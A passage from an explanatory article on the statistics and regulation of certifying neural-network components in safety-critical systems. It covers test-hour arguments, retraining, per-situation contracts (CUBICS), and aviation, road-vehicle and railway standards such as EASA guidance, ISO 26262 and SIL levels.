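If earlier evidence is worth $b$ failure-free hours, $t$ in the formula becomes $b + t$, and the engineers can test for $b$ fewer hours. To reach three billion hours with a test of 100,000 hours, they would need earlier evidence worth 2.9999 billion hours, so they would have to be almost certain of the result before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that strong in experience with similar products, good development practice and other sources, and did not find it.

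Evidence that a component has no dangerous faults at all can save more. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that a short program has none, and that in the worst case its failure rate is otherwise just above the limit $\lambda_0$. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program exceeds the limit is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-\lambda_0 t}}{0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-\lambda_0 t}}.$$

This falls to 5 percent after about $0.75/\lambda_0$ hours, a quarter of the usual number. Reviewers who were already 95 percent sure would need no test. Their confidence would come entirely from reasoning about the program. That may be justified for a simple geometric distance check backed by a proof, but it can't be for a network that interprets camera images, because its engineers already know that it makes mistakes. This is a good argument for putting the strictest requirements on a simple monitor.

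### Retraining and changed conditions

Test results apply only to the version of a component that was tested. A programmer who corrects a bug can often show that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. A retrained network may detect umbrellas better but traffic cones worse, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free demands restarts from zero after each retraining.

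Engineers can save some of the work by running the new version on old recordings. This is reasonable for a sign detector, because its output hardly affects what the camera sees in the next second, but less so for a planner, whose decisions change what happens afterwards. The recordings also become weaker evidence each time engineers use them to find and correct mistakes, since the network may have learned those particular scenes.

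Fresh recordings don't fully solve this problem if the engineers keep training and testing new versions until one passes. A version with exactly the maximum failure probability passes the test one time in twenty. If the engineers train 20 such versions and test each on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To correct for this, they would have to count the failed attempts too.

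The conditions can also change while the network stays the same, as in the earlier example of the two airports. One overall failure rate doesn't help engineers predict the effect of such a change, so some researchers propose a separate rate for each set of conditions.

### A contract for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, night" or "clear, daytime", and gives the component a separate contract for each. The assumption describes how likely the component is to be in that situation, and the guarantee gives the probability that it behaves safely there. Engineers update both with field data. Meanwhile, the component can run in shadow mode, where it processes real images but does not influence the vehicle.

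Each guarantee also has an explicit measure of uncertainty. If the component has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, then

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \text{belief} + a \times \text{uncertainty},$$

where $a$ is the engineers' guess before they have any data, usually 0.5. With no data the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is the guess. With thousands of observations the guess hardly matters.

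In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials. Herd and colleagues then tried the method on YOLOv12, an object-detection network, using 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The table shows the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
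| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog, so the poor result there barely affects the pooled rate. Those 22 are too few for a precise estimate, but under the method's own formulas, the true share in fog is probably between about 10 and 44 percent, which is still well below the average. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, since several of the 22 people may be in the same image.

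When Herd and colleagues recombined the rates for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, they got the same 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The separate rates don't change the number at the fault tree's leaf as long as the mix of situations stays the same. If the mix changes, engineers can use them to recalculate the total without starting again.

For Pai's sign detector, suppose fog at dawn affects one taxi operation in 1,000 and the engineers allot a tenth of the budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to failures in fog. The component may then fail in 2 percent of foggy operations, and showing that it meets this limit takes 150 failure-free tests in fog. Testers can seek out foggy conditions to run these tests, whereas it would take about 150,000 random operations to include 150 foggy ones. The engineers would also know that at an airport with ten times as much fog, failures in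 fog alone could use up the whole budget.

This depends on sorting the observations into the right situations. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of sorting mistakes by moving up to half of the clear-day results into other situations. The figures for a situation with plenty of data changed moderately, but those for fog at dawn or dusk changed visibly even after small mistakes. They conclude that misjudged conditions mainly make the situations look more alike and do not create false confidence.

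Their formulas suggest, however, that recording a few results under the wrong conditions could make the network seem both better and more thoroughly tested than it is. If 1 percent of the clear-day results, about 42 people, were wrongly recorded under fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for those conditions would double from 0.25 to 0.51. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03 because there would appear to be three times as much data.

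The way CUBICS handles unclear conditions can have the same effect. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 80 percent to one situation and 20 percent to another, CUBICS counts 0.8 of the observation towards the first and 0.2 towards the second. A weather sensor that gave every clear day a 1 percent chance of being a foggy dawn would therefore move the same 42 observations. Engineers could reduce the problem by ignoring small probabilities for rare situations.

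Herd and colleagues name several other limits. The method treats all missed people alike, although missing someone 5 metres ahead is much worse than missing someone on a distant pavement, so its results can't be used directly as failure rates in a fault tree. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Old observations keep their full weight, so the estimate is slow to reflect a change in performance. If a component missed 1 percent of 10,000 people and then began to miss 10 percent, the estimate after another 1,000 people would still be below 2 percent.

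They also leave combining contracts across several components to future work. The separate rates for each situation could help with this, because engineers could compare a detector and its monitor in the same conditions, such as fog. But they would still have to measure how often the two fail together in each situation.

### Why avionics software has no failure rate

Civil aviation assigns each piece of software a development assurance level instead of requiring a numerical failure rate, which avoids the problem of showing that failures are rare enough. The level depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be: catastrophic for A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D, and no effect on safety for E. Higher levels require a more rigorous development process, with more reviews, tests and independent checking.

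That process works less well for a neural network. Reviewers of ordinary software trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight to one. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, to find parts that no requirement explains. This measure reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes part in every calculation to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage.

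Pai therefore expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a failure probability for learned components. The probability would make up for some of the evidence that the development process no longer provides, but demonstrating it would require the large number of tests that aviation had avoided.

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that when a manufacturer needs a quantitative safety assessment, performance measurements should give a conservative estimate of how often the learned component fails. In one suggested procedure, engineers start with the error rate on known data and add a margin for the difference between known and new data. They convert the result into a failure probability and then account for later processing, such as Pai's rule of 6 images in 12. EASA warns that these error rates are averages. It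 adds in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research.

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, takes a different position in its draft standard for learned components. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They treat only failures of the hardware it runs on as random. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of errors.

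The two statements are compatible if the requirement includes the allowed failure rate. If a network may miss at most 10 percent of signs, it is "correct" when it misses 9 percent. But this only moves the rate from the fault tree to the requirement, and someone still has to work out why 10 percent is safe and test whether the network achieves it.

### What aviation regulators accept

For aircraft, EASA's guidance initially allows learned components only if they contain nothing at level A or B, and the draft standard also stops at level C. Both cover only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. For ground-based air traffic systems, the draft standard allows one level higher than EASA's guidance does.

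The limit makes it practical to show the required failure rate by flying. A major failure, which corresponds to level C, is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, so 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is met. A hundred aircraft could fly that many hours in a year. The same fleet would need a century for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

EASA wants manufacturers to supplement the initial tests by recording data in service, setting thresholds in advance, and checking that conditions still match those assumed in the design. They can then update the original safety assessment with the results. CUBICS could provide such updates if someone also records what the component missed. Where a design relies on redundant parts, EASA asks manufacturers to check that the parts' errors are uncorrelated, so they cannot simply multiply two failure rates.

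These rules are still unfinished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and bars continuous learning in safety-related systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human involvement. Consultation on the proposed issue closed on 12 August.

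The draft standard is late. According to Thomas and Conrad, the committee originally planned to publish it by the end of 2024. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, had given the end of 2026 as the target. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

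The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

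This agreement is a precedent for what evidence the FAA will consider, but it does not approve a product. It is also not a precedent for showing that a learned component meets a required failure rate. The function is at level D, where a failure is minor, and manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet the figure of $10^{-3}$ for minor failures. Engineers can also compare the network with the older algorithm on any input they choose, but a pedestrian detector has no such reference.

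Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists guidance, proposals and research, but no approved product (EASA, 2026). These public accounts show no certified aircraft system that has relied on a demonstrated failure probability for a learned component, but approval files are rarely public, so there may be exceptions.

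Research is going beyond level C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies overarching properties to a level A system. Under this approach, developers argue that the system has the right purpose, fulfils it correctly and does no unacceptable harm, and they choose the evidence for each claim. This gives them more freedom than a fixed list of objectives, but a level A failure still has to be extremely rare.

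The British Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025/04* (2025) is more general. It requires clear performance targets for AI components in their operating context. Developers should show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet these targets.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 divides the evidence for cars in much the same way. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than $10^{-8}$ per hour at level D, the strictest, but requires software to follow a process. Levels run from A to D, and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm.

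A low rating can be misleading for a learned component. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that a learned component classifies as suitable. If the component wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the system switches on where the driver needs to steer. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this as needing only quality management because the driver remains responsible. A separate analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The low rating depends on the driver, just as Boeing's classification of MCAS depended on the pilots.

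Under ISO 21448, developers set a limit on the remaining risk, for example that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. They then divide this limit into targets for different kinds of scenario and check these targets in simulation and on the road. This resembles how a safety objective is allocated in aviation, except that the limit comes from a comparison rather than a fixed table.

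ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles to both standards. It covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and hardware failures. The ISO draft's guidance on safety arguments for AI systems includes a section on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. Developers therefore have to decide how much the safety case should rely on a measured failure rate.

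For road vehicles, regulators have accepted a safety argument that uses estimated probabilities. BMW obtained approval for the car it assessed with the framework described earlier. Its engineers estimated the remaining risk by simulation, using experiments, field data and expert judgement. But the estimate is for the whole car, which has redundant systems and works only under restricted conditions, and BMW did not have to show that a single neural network has a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour.

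### Railways

Railway engineers have the least guidance. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but doesn't explain when engineers may use it or how to certify it. There is also no agreement on how reliable a learned obstacle detector has to be.

One analysis cited by Thomas and Conrad assigns safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3 to various driving functions. In railway practice, SIL 1 allows at most $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 3 at most $10^{-7}$. The German project safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1 percent per demand appropriate. If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, this amounts to $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1. Engineers could show it with 300 obstacles, provided they place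 them on a test track instead of waiting to meet them in operation. For SIL 3, the same train would need a detector that misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, and engineers would have to test it with 30,000.

Some engineers would rather use the human driver as the standard, but estimates of human performance differ widely. A simple assumption of one error per 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets. A more recent study found that drivers can prevent only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, which makes the goal of 1 percent look very strict. However, a train often can't stop within the distance its driver can see, so even a perfect detector with the same view would not prevent many of those collisions. A fair comparison would count only obstacles that appear while the train can still stop or slow down enough to matter.

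Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach at most an initial safety integrity level (SIL). For stricter levels, they propose combining it with conventional components, a second network of a different kind, or checks against maps and position data. To claim SIL 3 for the combination, engineers would still have to measure how often its parts miss the same obstacle.
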